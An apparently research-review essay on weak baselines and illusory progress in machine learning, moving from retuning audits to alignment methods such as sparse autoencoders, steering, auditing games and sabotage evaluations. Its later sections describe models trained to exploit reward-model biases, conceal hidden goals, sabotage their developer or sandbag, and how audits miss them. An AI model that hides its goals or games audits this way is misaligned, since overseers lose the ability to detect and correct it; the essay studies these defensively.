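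A more direct test is to retune old and new methods together and see which improve. If researchers already tune baselines as carefully as their own methods, neither should improve much. *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (Luo, Shi and Wu, 2024) did this for graph networks, which make predictions about linked items, such as the topic of a paper in a web of citations. Classic graph networks pass information between neighbouring items, while the newer graph transformers can connect any pair. Luo and colleagues tuned three classic models and seven transformers over the same ranges of settings, also tuned any settings specific to each transformer, and ran each model five times.

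On the eight datasets where linked items tend to be alike, retuning raised the average accuracy of GCN, a classic model, by 2.8 points over its previously published scores, and that of Polynormer, one of the best transformers, by 0.04 points. Both models were retuned over the same ranges of settings, taken from the Polynormer paper, where Polynormer had already been tuned over them. GCN's earlier scores came from two papers that proposed transformers, one of which was the Polynormer paper. This pattern is what unequal tuning would produce, and it appeared several years after the checklists began.

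A classic model came first on 17 of the 18 datasets, but that count overstates the classics' advantage. On Cora, a citation network, the best transformer led GCN by 2.9 points in the published scores. After retuning, GCN led by 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs, so the two are better described as tied. Luo and colleagues also allowed the classic models normalization layers and shortcut connections, which some of the original versions lacked. The resulting models are arguably no longer quite the classic ones, though the additions are unrelated to connecting distant items, which was supposed to be the transformers' advantage.

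*Can Classic GNNs Be Strong Baselines for Graph-level Tasks?* (2025) extended the comparison to predictions about whole graphs. Its retrained transformers did not surpass their published scores, so it used the published ones, which favors the transformers if anything. Here too, the transformers' inventors seem to have left little room for retraining to improve their models.

On this evidence, the third premise is doubtful for tuning but looks more plausible for luck. In a table of 21 reasoning models, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports that the original evaluations of 12 averaged results over at least 16 answers per question on their main small test. In 2017, by contrast, reinforcement learning papers commonly used five runs or fewer. However, sampling more answers from one trained model takes much less compute than training it again, and it doesn't account for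 luck in training.

### Recommender systems, audited again

Recommender systems offer the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because researchers have audited them repeatedly since 2019. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (Petrov and Macdonald, 2022) examined BERT4Rec, a popular model that predicts the next item a user will choose. BERT4Rec's inventors had reported that it beat an older model, SASRec, on all four of their datasets. Petrov and Macdonald found 134 comparisons of the two models in 40 peer-reviewed papers. BERT4Rec won 86, lost 32 and tied 16.

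Much of the disagreement probably came from training time. At its default settings, the original code stopped training far too early and needed up to 30 times as much training to reach the published scores. Other public implementations also had problems. On one film-rating dataset, the best implementation scored almost three times as high as the worst when both used their default settings. Properly trained, BERT4Rec matched or beat several later models, but some papers had compared their models with an undertrained version.

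So BERT4Rec's original advance over SASRec was real, but some later advances over BERT4Rec were not. Releasing the code didn't prevent these false advances and may have made them more likely, since its default settings produced a weak baseline that looked official.

Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, then tried to reproduce five neural models that infer a user's current intent, all published in top-level outlets. Each performed worse than at least one traditional, non-neural model. In the 2019 audit by two of the same researchers, simple or non-neural methods outperformed 11 of 12 models.

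Five out of five is no improvement on 11 out of 12, but both samples are tiny, and the researchers chose the papers because they suspected a problem. The result shows that the fault persisted in at least one area of the field six years after a well-known paper described it in detail.

### Forecasting and fluid simulation

Research on long-term forecasting of time series, such as electricity demand, has shared datasets, public code and frequent record results. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, trained about 5,000 networks to compare eight leading models on 14 datasets. Slight changes to the setup or the error measure were enough to undo the impression that each new model was an advance. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, a position paper at ICML 2026, attributes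 contradictory results to design differences that researchers treat as mere implementation details.

These audits share a weakness in that each tested only a handful of hand-picked models. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) avoided this by searching for every article that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. They left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique, because researchers already knew they were slower.

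McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles, 76 of which claimed to beat the standard method. They judged those 76 by two rules. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a numerical solver can always run faster on a coarser grid. The baseline also had to be an efficient method for the problem. Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 met both, and two were doubtful.

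They then re-tested the methods in ten articles, most of them highly cited, against a stronger baseline. The stronger baseline was at least a hundred times as fast as the original in nine cases, and it beat the machine learning method in seven. The machine learning method kept an advantage in the other three.

The 79% is the closest anyone has come to a real rate, though it covers only this one literature. It depends on the judgment of two specialists in numerical methods, who might be expected to favor those methods. But they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure, and the re-tests mostly support their judgments. Many of the articles also come from physics and engineering rather than from conferences with checklists, so the figure is better evidence of how strong the temptation is than of whether checklists reduce it.

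### Reasoning in language models

Mathematical reasoning is the busiest recent field. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and described its training. Many teams then used reinforcement learning to improve smaller models, rewarding a model whenever a program confirmed that its answer was right. Nearly all of this work came after the checklists, so it is a useful test of the fourth premise.

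*A Sober Look* re-tested these models using the same software for all of them and settings suited to each, averaging ten runs on the smallest tests. Many of the models descended from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. It scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, a competition test with 30 questions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar re-test with 32 answers per question. Both studies tested the same three descendants of R1-Distill-1.5B.

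| Score on AIME 2024 | Reported | *A Sober Look* | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

Open-RS3's 18-point lead over its starting model almost disappeared in both re-tests. DeepScaleR kept more than half of its lead and also did well on other tests. *A Sober Look* found no significant improvement for STILL-3, but the model may well have a small real gain that tests of 30 or 40 questions can't confirm. It scored 6 points above its starting model on AIME 2024 and slightly above it on four of the other five tests.

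Tu and colleagues list 14 reported scores from seven models. On average, the reported scores were about 2 points higher than the re-tests, but six of the 14 were lower. On AIME 2024 alone, six of the seven reported scores were higher than the re-test, and the average excess was 5 points. One possible explanation is that teams chose which model to publish partly by its score on that test. But some of the original teams had sampled and averaged answers differently, and Tu and colleagues treat the gaps as evidence that scores are sensitive to the setup.

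Reinforcement learning did better on models that had no earlier training in reasoning. In *A Sober Look*, several such models improved significantly, but supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, usually gave larger gains that carried over better to newer tests.

#### Starting scores that were too low

A gain also looks too large if the score before training is measured too low. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. They compared each paper's starting score with the model developer's figure or the one in *A Sober Look*, and found that most of the papers had reported starting scores that were too low. In several cases, the trained model scored below the correct starting score. The likely causes were mundane, such as the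 wrong prompt format, a poor sampling temperature or a program that failed to recognise correct answers.

The most surprising of the seven papers reported that random rewards improved Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B model by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, while correct rewards improved it by about 29 points. The paper's starting score was about 49%, but *A Sober Look* measured 64.3% for the same model. With that higher starting score, the gain from random rewards would have been only about 6 points.

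The subtraction may be unfair to the paper, because a better test setup might also have raised the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without re-testing the trained models, so they argue only that the evidence for these methods was inadequate, not that the methods fail. Their check is also not fully independent of *A Sober Look*, since they used its figures and Prabhu worked on both.

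Other researchers suspected that the model's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. It completed none of the problems in a set published after its own release. When the researchers trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems instead, correct rewards steadily improved its performance but random ones did not.

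*Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the question as open. Besides memorised answers, it lists two other possible explanations. A quirk of the training algorithm may reinforce whatever the model already tends to do, or the gains may come from the model's general strength, since in one study random rewards also produced gains outside the Qwen family.

Memorisation can't explain every gain from reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found almost no memorised problems in Minerva, another mathematics test. Yet in *A Sober Look*, Oat-Zero, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards, scored 34.4% on Minerva, against 17.3% for the original model. Some of that gain may come from practice with the format. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B led it by 27% on average, but that most of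 the lead disappeared once the original model also had a chance to get used to the task. The higher score still matters to someone who wants a model to use, but it doesn't show that training taught the model to reason better.

#### A bug that weakened everybody's baseline

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent case of a false gain. The standard way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Several papers, at least one at NeurIPS 2025 and another at ICLR 2026, claimed better results from mixing the two.

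Several of those papers had weak baselines because of a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training libraries can process each batch of examples in small pieces and add up the corrections before updating the model. Under one common setting, DeepSpeed kept only the corrections from the first piece and dropped the rest without warning. A second, smaller bug in another library gave some words too much weight. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of supervised fine-tuning on six tests from 48.3 to 54.0, close to the 53.8 achieved with an independent program. The mixed methods ran on different software, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baseline scores.

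With the bugs fixed, the standard recipe averaged 57.0 on mathematics tests, compared with the 53.2 reported for SRFT, the best mixed method. On Llama the standard recipe led by 22 points, though some of the mixed methods' scores came from a different prompt format. SRFT still scored higher on science and general knowledge, 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues also concede that a mixed method might help if applied after proper fine-tuning, which none of the papers had tested.

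SRFT's baseline had a different problem, a learning rate ten times lower than other teams used. Using the other teams' settings raised the baseline's score by 5.5 points and cut SRFT's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1. So untuned baselines were still inflating reported gains in 2025. Another team copied its baseline scores from an earlier paper, as recommender researchers had done years before, and the bug had affected those scores.

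None of these audits supports the fourth premise. Gaps between claimed and real gains remain common wherever somebody has looked closely, including in the re-tests of language-model optimizers. The audits don't show that the gaps have grown either, because no two audits measured them the same way.

### A count of errors that went up

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure to several years of published papers, using a language model to search them for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas, faulty calculations and tables that contradict the text. The average rose from 3.8 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2021 to 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025, and from 4.1 at ICLR 2018 to 5.2 at ICLR 2025. Human experts checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%).

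The number of mistakes per paper rose fastest at the conference with the most demanding checklist, but this doesn't necessarily mean that checklists are ineffective. Papers may now have longer appendices with more formulas and tables, so they could contain more mistakes even if authors are as careful as before. Checklists may have contributed to this by asking authors to document more. The number of mistakes per page or per equation would be more informative.

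The count also measures mistakes, which are different from illusory progress. A paper that compares its method with an untuned baseline could be truthful and contain no mistakes, while a sign error in an appendix usually doesn't affect whether a method works. The study is reasonable evidence that peer review at a growing conference lets more mistakes through per paper, but it provides very little evidence about whether comparisons have become fairer.

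### Why the cause is hard to establish

Even a clear fall in illusory progress would be hard to attribute to the safeguards. NeurIPS introduced its checklist for every author at once, so there is no comparison group from the same conference and year. Comparing conferences doesn't solve this, because authors choose where to submit. Free code hosting, public model libraries and a wider open-science movement were also changing researchers' habits at every conference, and the early audits probably changed some researchers' minds too.

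Growth in the field also makes counts of illusory results misleading. The number of papers at the main conferences has risen roughly tenfold in a decade. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 papers once reported illusory gains, and that the safeguards halved the rate. With 10,000 papers there would now be 2,000 such cases, five times as many as before. Somebody who collects examples would conclude that the problem had become much worse, even though the rate had fallen.

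Auditors also choose fields where they expect to find problems. If they pick the most suspect field of the day each time, the results will look equally bad every time, however much other fields have improved. McGreivy and Hakim removed this bias within the literature they reviewed by including every article that met their criteria, but they still chose which literature to review.

### Three accounts of what changed

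One account is that norms improved and checklists helped to set them. Papers now ordinarily report how many runs an average covers, and a reviewer who asks for error bars can point to a question on an official checklist. This account best fits the habits that take little effort. It doesn't explain why baseline tuning, which the NeurIPS checklist barely covers, still looks much as it did in 2019.

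The statistician David Donoho gives most of the credit to what he calls frictionless reproducibility, in which researchers share data, share code and compete on common challenges. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), he argues that fields advance quickly once researchers do all three. Recht makes a similar argument for re-running other people's work. The best evidence for this view is how quickly researchers now find errors. *A Sober Look* appeared in April 2025, a month after the Open-RS paper it corrected, because the models were public and anyone could test them. The recommender papers had gone up to four years without a systematic check.

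But sharing also spreads faults. The DeepSpeed bug weakened baselines in several papers because so many teams used the same library, and it lasted about a year and a half. Shared benchmarks can mislead as well. In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) argue that forecasting researchers now compete to lower two error measures on a fixed set of datasets, whether or not that makes forecasts more useful. The field had all of Donoho's ingredients, yet Brigato and colleagues found no model that was clearly best. Donoho's account is better at explaining how a field corrects errors quickly than how it makes fair comparisons in the first place.

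A more pessimistic view is that incentives defeat reporting rules. Sculley, Snoek and colleagues warned in *Winner's Curse?* (2018) that the field rewarded "wins" over earlier methods and that rigour was not keeping up with the pace of publication. A team that spends a month tuning its baseline makes its own paper less impressive. The fluid-flow articles fit this view well. Only four of the 82 reported that machine learning did worse, and the articles with strong baselines tended to claim smaller gains. Nine of the ten most cited had weak baselines, which is close to the overall rate, so weak baselines don't seem to have discouraged citation.

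If incentives are the problem, conferences need to reward people who find faults. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that machine learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track for reviewed work that challenges published papers. They included an example submission about a paper that ICLR 2025 had selected for a talk. Critics might pick famous targets to get attention, and a mistaken refutation could damage a sound paper. Reviewers would have to hold critics to the standard those critics demand of others, which includes testing a properly tuned version of the method they criticise. The reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026 does part of what they proposed by giving work that re-examines published results a conference presentation.

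These accounts overlap, but they predict different things. If checklists matter, authors who have to answer a question about baseline tuning should tune their baselines better than authors who don't. A conference could test this by asking a random half of its authors the question when they register, early enough for them to run more experiments. NeurIPS has randomised parts of its reviewing before, so this is feasible. If sharing matters most, gains should hold up better in fields with public code and common challenges, whatever their conferences require. If incentives matter most, neither checklists nor sharing should do much until refutations help researchers' careers, and baselines should improve first in the fields where critics are most active.

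All of these tests need the same missing measurement, the share of claimed gains that survive a fair comparison in a random sample of papers. If the true share of illusory gains fell from 50% to 30% between two years, auditors would need about 93 papers from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. They would have to retune every baseline with the same budget as the new method and decide in advance what counts as a surviving gain. The median cost of reproducing a single ICML talk is $8,900, and some papers cost far more, so the audit would probably cost millions of dollars unless it kept to small experiments. The companies that sponsor these conferences could afford that, though it would be expensive for a research group. AI agents could do much of the work if people checked their failures.

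## Baselines, budgets and selection rules in alignment research

Auditors of recommender systems can start from a score that the whole field accepts, but alignment researchers often can't. They want to know whether a model pursues a hidden goal, or which concept a pattern inside it represents, and nobody has known correct answers to either question. They therefore measure proxies, such as whether a language model can guess what the pattern responds to, and a method can improve on a proxy without getting better at answering the original question.

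The natural baseline is also easy to overlook, because it may hardly look like a method. For an elaborate tool that changes a model's behaviour, the baseline is a prompt that asks the model to behave differently. If the tool reads a model's internal state, the baseline is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity whose weights a researcher fits to labelled examples.

Much alignment research also first appears on company blogs and forums, where conference checklists don't apply. Google DeepMind published a blog post with its negative results on the tool discussed next, and a leading variant of that tool first appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site.

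### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many candidate concepts, called features. At each word, the activity is a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list, most of it zeros, and then rebuilds x from that list. Training minimises

loss = squared error in rebuilding x + λ × number of active features,

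where λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as posts about baseball. Nothing in the loss rewards features for matching human concepts, so any match is a by-product that researchers have to test for.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested whether autoencoders help to predict properties of a text from a model's activity. For each dataset, the study used validation scores to choose the best probe from a toolkit of ordinary methods, and then from the same toolkit with autoencoder probes added. Adding probes can't lower the best validation score, so only the test score can show whether they helped. The autoencoder probes did not consistently improve it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, adds that they did worse than logistic regression,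 a standard linear probe, even with scarce data, noisy labels or shifted test data.

Another use is *steering*, which means changing a model's output by turning a feature up or down. Wu, Arora and colleagues compared steering methods in *AxBench* (2025), where a model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working in a given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, explain the scoring. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the harmonic mean combines them:

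score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept).

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by forcing in the concept at the expense of everything else. Prompting scored highest. Autoencoders also scored lower than a much simpler steering method based on the difference between the model's average activity with and without the concept.

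Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in 2025 that autoencoders also gave disappointing results on a safety-relevant detection task. The team announced in the title of its report that it was giving autoencoder research lower priority.

### Did the critics use the right features?

Defenders of steering reply that the critics chose features badly. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that detect something in the input from features that change what the model writes. One feature was strongly active on the word "primary", but turning it up only made the model repeat "school". They propose choosing features by their effect on the output. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a selection rule that outperformed this one on all three models they tested.

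Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts and kept the 50 best matches. They chose the steering strength for each feature from 20 values, whereas by their account AxBench had used one value for every feature. To avoid rewarding luck, they chose each strength using some of the responses and scored it on the others. Steering with the features for several of the topics scored about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model.

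That tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because the LoRA score came from the AxBench paper, which tested LoRA on different concepts. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the AxBench ones. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered only towards concepts for which they had found a good feature, which is little help to a user who already has a concept in mind. Prompting still scored highest, although they did no tuning for it.

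They suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Whether it is unfair depends on the claim. Prompting is a fair baseline for a method meant to make a model talk about baseball, because anyone with that goal should use whatever works best. But a prompt can't show whether a particular feature represents baseball, and for that purpose the experiments are good evidence that many features affect the output as their labels suggest.

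The other main reply is that the main purpose of autoencoders is discovery, not prediction or steering. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept somebody has already thought of, whereas an autoencoder might reveal one nobody was looking for. Auditing games, discussed below, have tested this.

### Comparisons with random features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) compared trained autoencoders with baselines built from random features, to check whether the usual metrics detect any benefit from training. According to Chanin, the baselines did as well as the trained autoencoders on three common tests: automatic labelling, prediction from a few features, and editing the model's behaviour.

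This result could mean that the autoencoders learned little, or that the tests are too easy to show what they learned. Either way, a paper that reports a good score on one of these tests without a random baseline has not shown that its autoencoder found real concepts.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend partly on the random seed. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder with a different seed, so an interesting feature from one training run may be missing from the next.

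### What the shared test suites hold fixed

Two suites presented at ICML 2025 were designed to make comparisons in this field fairer. One was *SAEBench*, for which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. Within each comparison, the suite fixes the language model, layer, amount of training data and scoring code, but not computation, so wider autoencoders get more of it. *SAEBench* also recommends testing each design at several levels of sparsity, because many scores depend on how many features are active.

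Better scores on the usual proxy, accurate rebuilding with few active features, did not reliably mean better scores on the other metrics. The Matryoshka design, which learns concepts at several levels of detail, was somewhat worse than its rivals at rebuilding but came first on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that other methods beat autoencoders on several of the suite's tasks. The suite can therefore help someone choose between autoencoders, but not decide whether to use one.

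Chanin, who had helped to build SAEBench, later audited six of its metrics. He scored one autoencoder five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the gap is unlikely to be noise:

smallest reliable gap = 2.78 × √2 × standard deviation.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
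| Automatic labelling | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two metrics measure what happens to probes when researchers switch off the features most relevant to a concept. For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable gap is almost as large as the score.

Both metrics also failed more basic checks. At some settings, their scores fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoder worse. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder by hand for artificial data whose true features were known. On spurious correlation removal, it scored below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both metrics.

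This weakens the case for Matryoshka, which came first on five metrics, including both of these. Karvonen and colleagues cited spurious correlation removal and feature absorption as showing the clearest differences between designs, with leads of 30–40%. Chanin's audit did not cover feature absorption.

The remaining metrics often fail to detect the small differences that most papers report. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, each seed produced a different winner, so a team that trained each variant once would have reported a winner decided by chance.

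The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares a wider range of methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fix the tasks, the language models, the metrics and the altered inputs used to test each explanation. They also keep a private test set. One track is about finding *circuits*, the parts of a model that do most of the work on a task. Its central measure is

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing),

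where each term is the model's preference for one answer over another with only those parts working normally. If the preference is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 with every part disrupted, faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark measures this at ten circuit sizes, so a method can't win by picking a convenient size.

It also includes random circuits as a control. Their average distance from perfect faithfulness was about 0.7, whereas the best method was usually within 0.15 of it. One published method did worse than random circuits in three of the 11 combinations of model and task.

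A high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right circuit. Mueller and colleagues built a small model whose true circuit they knew. A method that measures the effect of each connection directly had the best faithfulness score on GPT-2, but did worse than random at identifying the known circuit in the small model. They suggest that it may have had too few examples because it is slow to run. A benchmark that gave every method the same amount of computation would have made this slowness explicit.

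The other track tests methods for locating a particular concept, such as the position of the correct answer in a list. Autoencoder features did no better than the model's raw neurons, and on a set of school science questions they scored 9 to 14 points lower on average. SAEBench, by contrast, had found that autoencoders beat raw neurons at prediction. The results probably differ because SAEBench allowed only a few units per concept, which favours features that each represent one thing, while this benchmark allowed any number. An autoencoder may therefore be useful to a person who wants to inspect a handful of features, but still do worse than neurons when a program can use all of them.

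An open competition has already used the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods that transform the model's activity in more flexible, non-linear ways brought large gains in locating concepts. These methods need a further control, because a flexible enough transformation might compute the concept itself instead of finding it in the model. Running the same method on an untrained model would help distinguish these two cases.

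### Does a safety score just track capability?

Even a precise safety benchmark can mislead if more capable models score better on it whether or not anyone has worked on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, proposes a test for this. Researchers combine each model's scores on general benchmarks into one capability score, then calculate how strongly it correlates with the safety score across many models. If the correlation is high, a company could present general capability gains as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

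Suppose that across many models the expected safety score is 20 + 0.8 × capability. A company's model with a capability score of 60 gets the expected safety score of 68. Its successor, with a capability score of 70, gets a safety score of 77. The safety score has risen by 9 points, but 8 of those would be expected from the rise in capability, which leaves 1 point for the company's safety work.

If a safety benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, a new safety method needs a baseline of equal capability, ideally the same model without the method. The property being measured may still be important. A benchmark that produced random numbers would have no correlation with capability, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, and the test is useful only alongside checks for noise like Chanin's.

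### Auditing games as hidden tests

An *auditing game* applies the idea of a hidden test set to hidden goals. One team trains a model to pursue a particular goal and conceal it, and other teams investigate the model without knowing the goal.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a language model the goal of pleasing reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these biases. The model began to exploit the other five too, which is good evidence that it had learned a general goal rather than 47 separate habits.

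| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, autoencoders | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model, training data, autoencoders | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model and training data, no autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Over 70 | No |

Team 1's time of 1.5 hours is weaker evidence for autoencoders than it seems, because it is the fastest time among several people. The organisers had planned a single team with access to autoencoders, but split it in two after one member found the answer in that time.

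Marks and colleagues then tried a simple baseline, a small search program that ranks documents by similarity of meaning. When they used the sentence that had led team 1 to the answer as the query, one of the invented documents came 20th, so an auditor could have found it without looking inside the model. But autoencoders worked in some cases where the search failed, such as when the input was just an example of the odd behaviour. This is the best evidence so far that autoencoders can reveal something a simple baseline misses, although the researchers already knew the answer when they made the comparison.

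Four teams are too few to rank tools, and people can't play the same game twice. Auditors also differ in skill, as *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the people with an AI agent. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, in four versions each, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses.

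With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has a second language model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Autoencoders gave little benefit overall. In one case they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but three other tools raised it to 14 or 15.

The same agent used every tool, so differences in the investigator's capability can't explain the ranking. The budgets were less equal, because each investigation ended after the agent had written 25,000 tokens, and text produced by the tools didn't count towards that limit. Excluding the second language model's work favoured the winning tools.

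Sheshadri and colleagues sensibly set aside 12 models for developing the tools, but their results for individual behaviours cover all four versions, including the development models. The model on which autoencoders helped was one of the 12. All 12 had received the weaker of two kinds of training in concealment. On models with the stronger kind, tools that read or changed a model's internal activity did worse on average than conversation alone. Stronger concealment is the obvious explanation, but the tools may also have been fitted too closely to the development models.

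AuditBench contains no innocent models, so it can't measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two harmless models alongside three they had trained to sabotage the models' developer, Anthropic. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly. Random guessing would achieve this once in 32 tries, or once in ten if the auditor knew there were three saboteurs.

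The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over about 2,100 conversations hid it. With Anthropic's released model as the baseline, all three saboteurs would have stood out, but so would the two harmless models, because the extra training had made them more erratic too. Distinguishing sabotage from this side effect required a baseline with similar extra training.

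### Do planted goals resemble natural ones?

A model might acquire an unwanted goal without anyone planting it, and nobody knows how closely that goal would resemble a planted one. Planted goals may be easier to find. In the 2025 game, the model had learned from documents that stated the key facts outright, and all three successful teams found those documents. A natural goal could come from many small influences in the training data, with no such document to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity.

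Planted goals could also be harder to find than natural ones in one respect. The organisers train the models to keep planted goals secret, while a model might not hide a natural goal.

AuditBench shows that an auditing agent's success depends heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Because the training method alone can more than halve the success rate, no single figure can predict how often auditors would find a natural goal. The ranking of tools also changed with the training method, so the best tool for one type of planted goal may not be the best for a real audit.

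The need for secrecy also limits auditing tests. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public copy of the 2025 model, which lets anyone compare tools on it. But people who have read about the model can no longer audit it blind, and neither can AI agents trained on text that describes it, so organisers need new models for each serious test. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested ten ways of detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, one of its teams trained new models for another to investigate.

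### Which rules still work

Some rules from other fields apply to alignment research unchanged. Researchers can choose a steering strength or an auditing tool on one set of examples and report results on another, as they would for an image classifier. They can also train an autoencoder with several random seeds. Random controls take little effort to add and have already cast doubt on several metrics.

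Tuning budgets need adapting for alignment research because trials of different methods use different resources. Trying 20 steering strengths takes computing time, whereas writing 20 prompts takes a person's time or calls to another model. A fair comparison should count both and give the baseline, such as a prompt or linear probe, as much effort as the new tool. An untuned baseline would often be a prompt that somebody wrote once. Hidden tests also need to include harmless models as controls and models with goals planted in several different ways.

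Without a trusted metric, these rules can make matters worse. Suppose a competition gave every team 20 trials, chose each team's autoencoder on validation data and used targeted probe perturbation as the score. At settings where that score falls during training, the competition would reward the team that trained its autoencoder least, even though every team followed the same rules. A fixed test set can also overstate how well a defence works, because real adversaries adapt to the defence.

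Artificial data and planted goals provide known answers where there would otherwise be none, but somebody has to check that success on them carries over to real models. When developers discover an unwanted behaviour that nobody planted, they could help by keeping the details private at first and giving outside auditors the model, alongside a version without the behaviour, to test whether they can identify it.

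## Reporting and outside checking in alignment evaluations

Many alignment evaluations count how often a model deceives its user, cheats on a task or sabotages the work, rather than comparing two methods. The best possible result is zero, but a low count can be misleading even if nobody tuned anything unfairly. The test may be too small, the program that checks the transcripts may miss incidents, or the developer may publish only the tests that came out well. Reporting safeguards used elsewhere in machine learning can catch some of these problems, though most of the safeguards need adapting.

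### What zero incidents can show

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage.

How reassuring a zero is depends on the number of independent trials. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n trials, the chance of seeing no incidents is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

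upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

After 300 trials without an incident, the upper limit on the incident rate is about 1%. A model with a true rate of 1% would complete all 300 trials without an incident about 5% of the time. If people then gave it a million tasks a day, it would misbehave in about 10,000 of them. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an incident.

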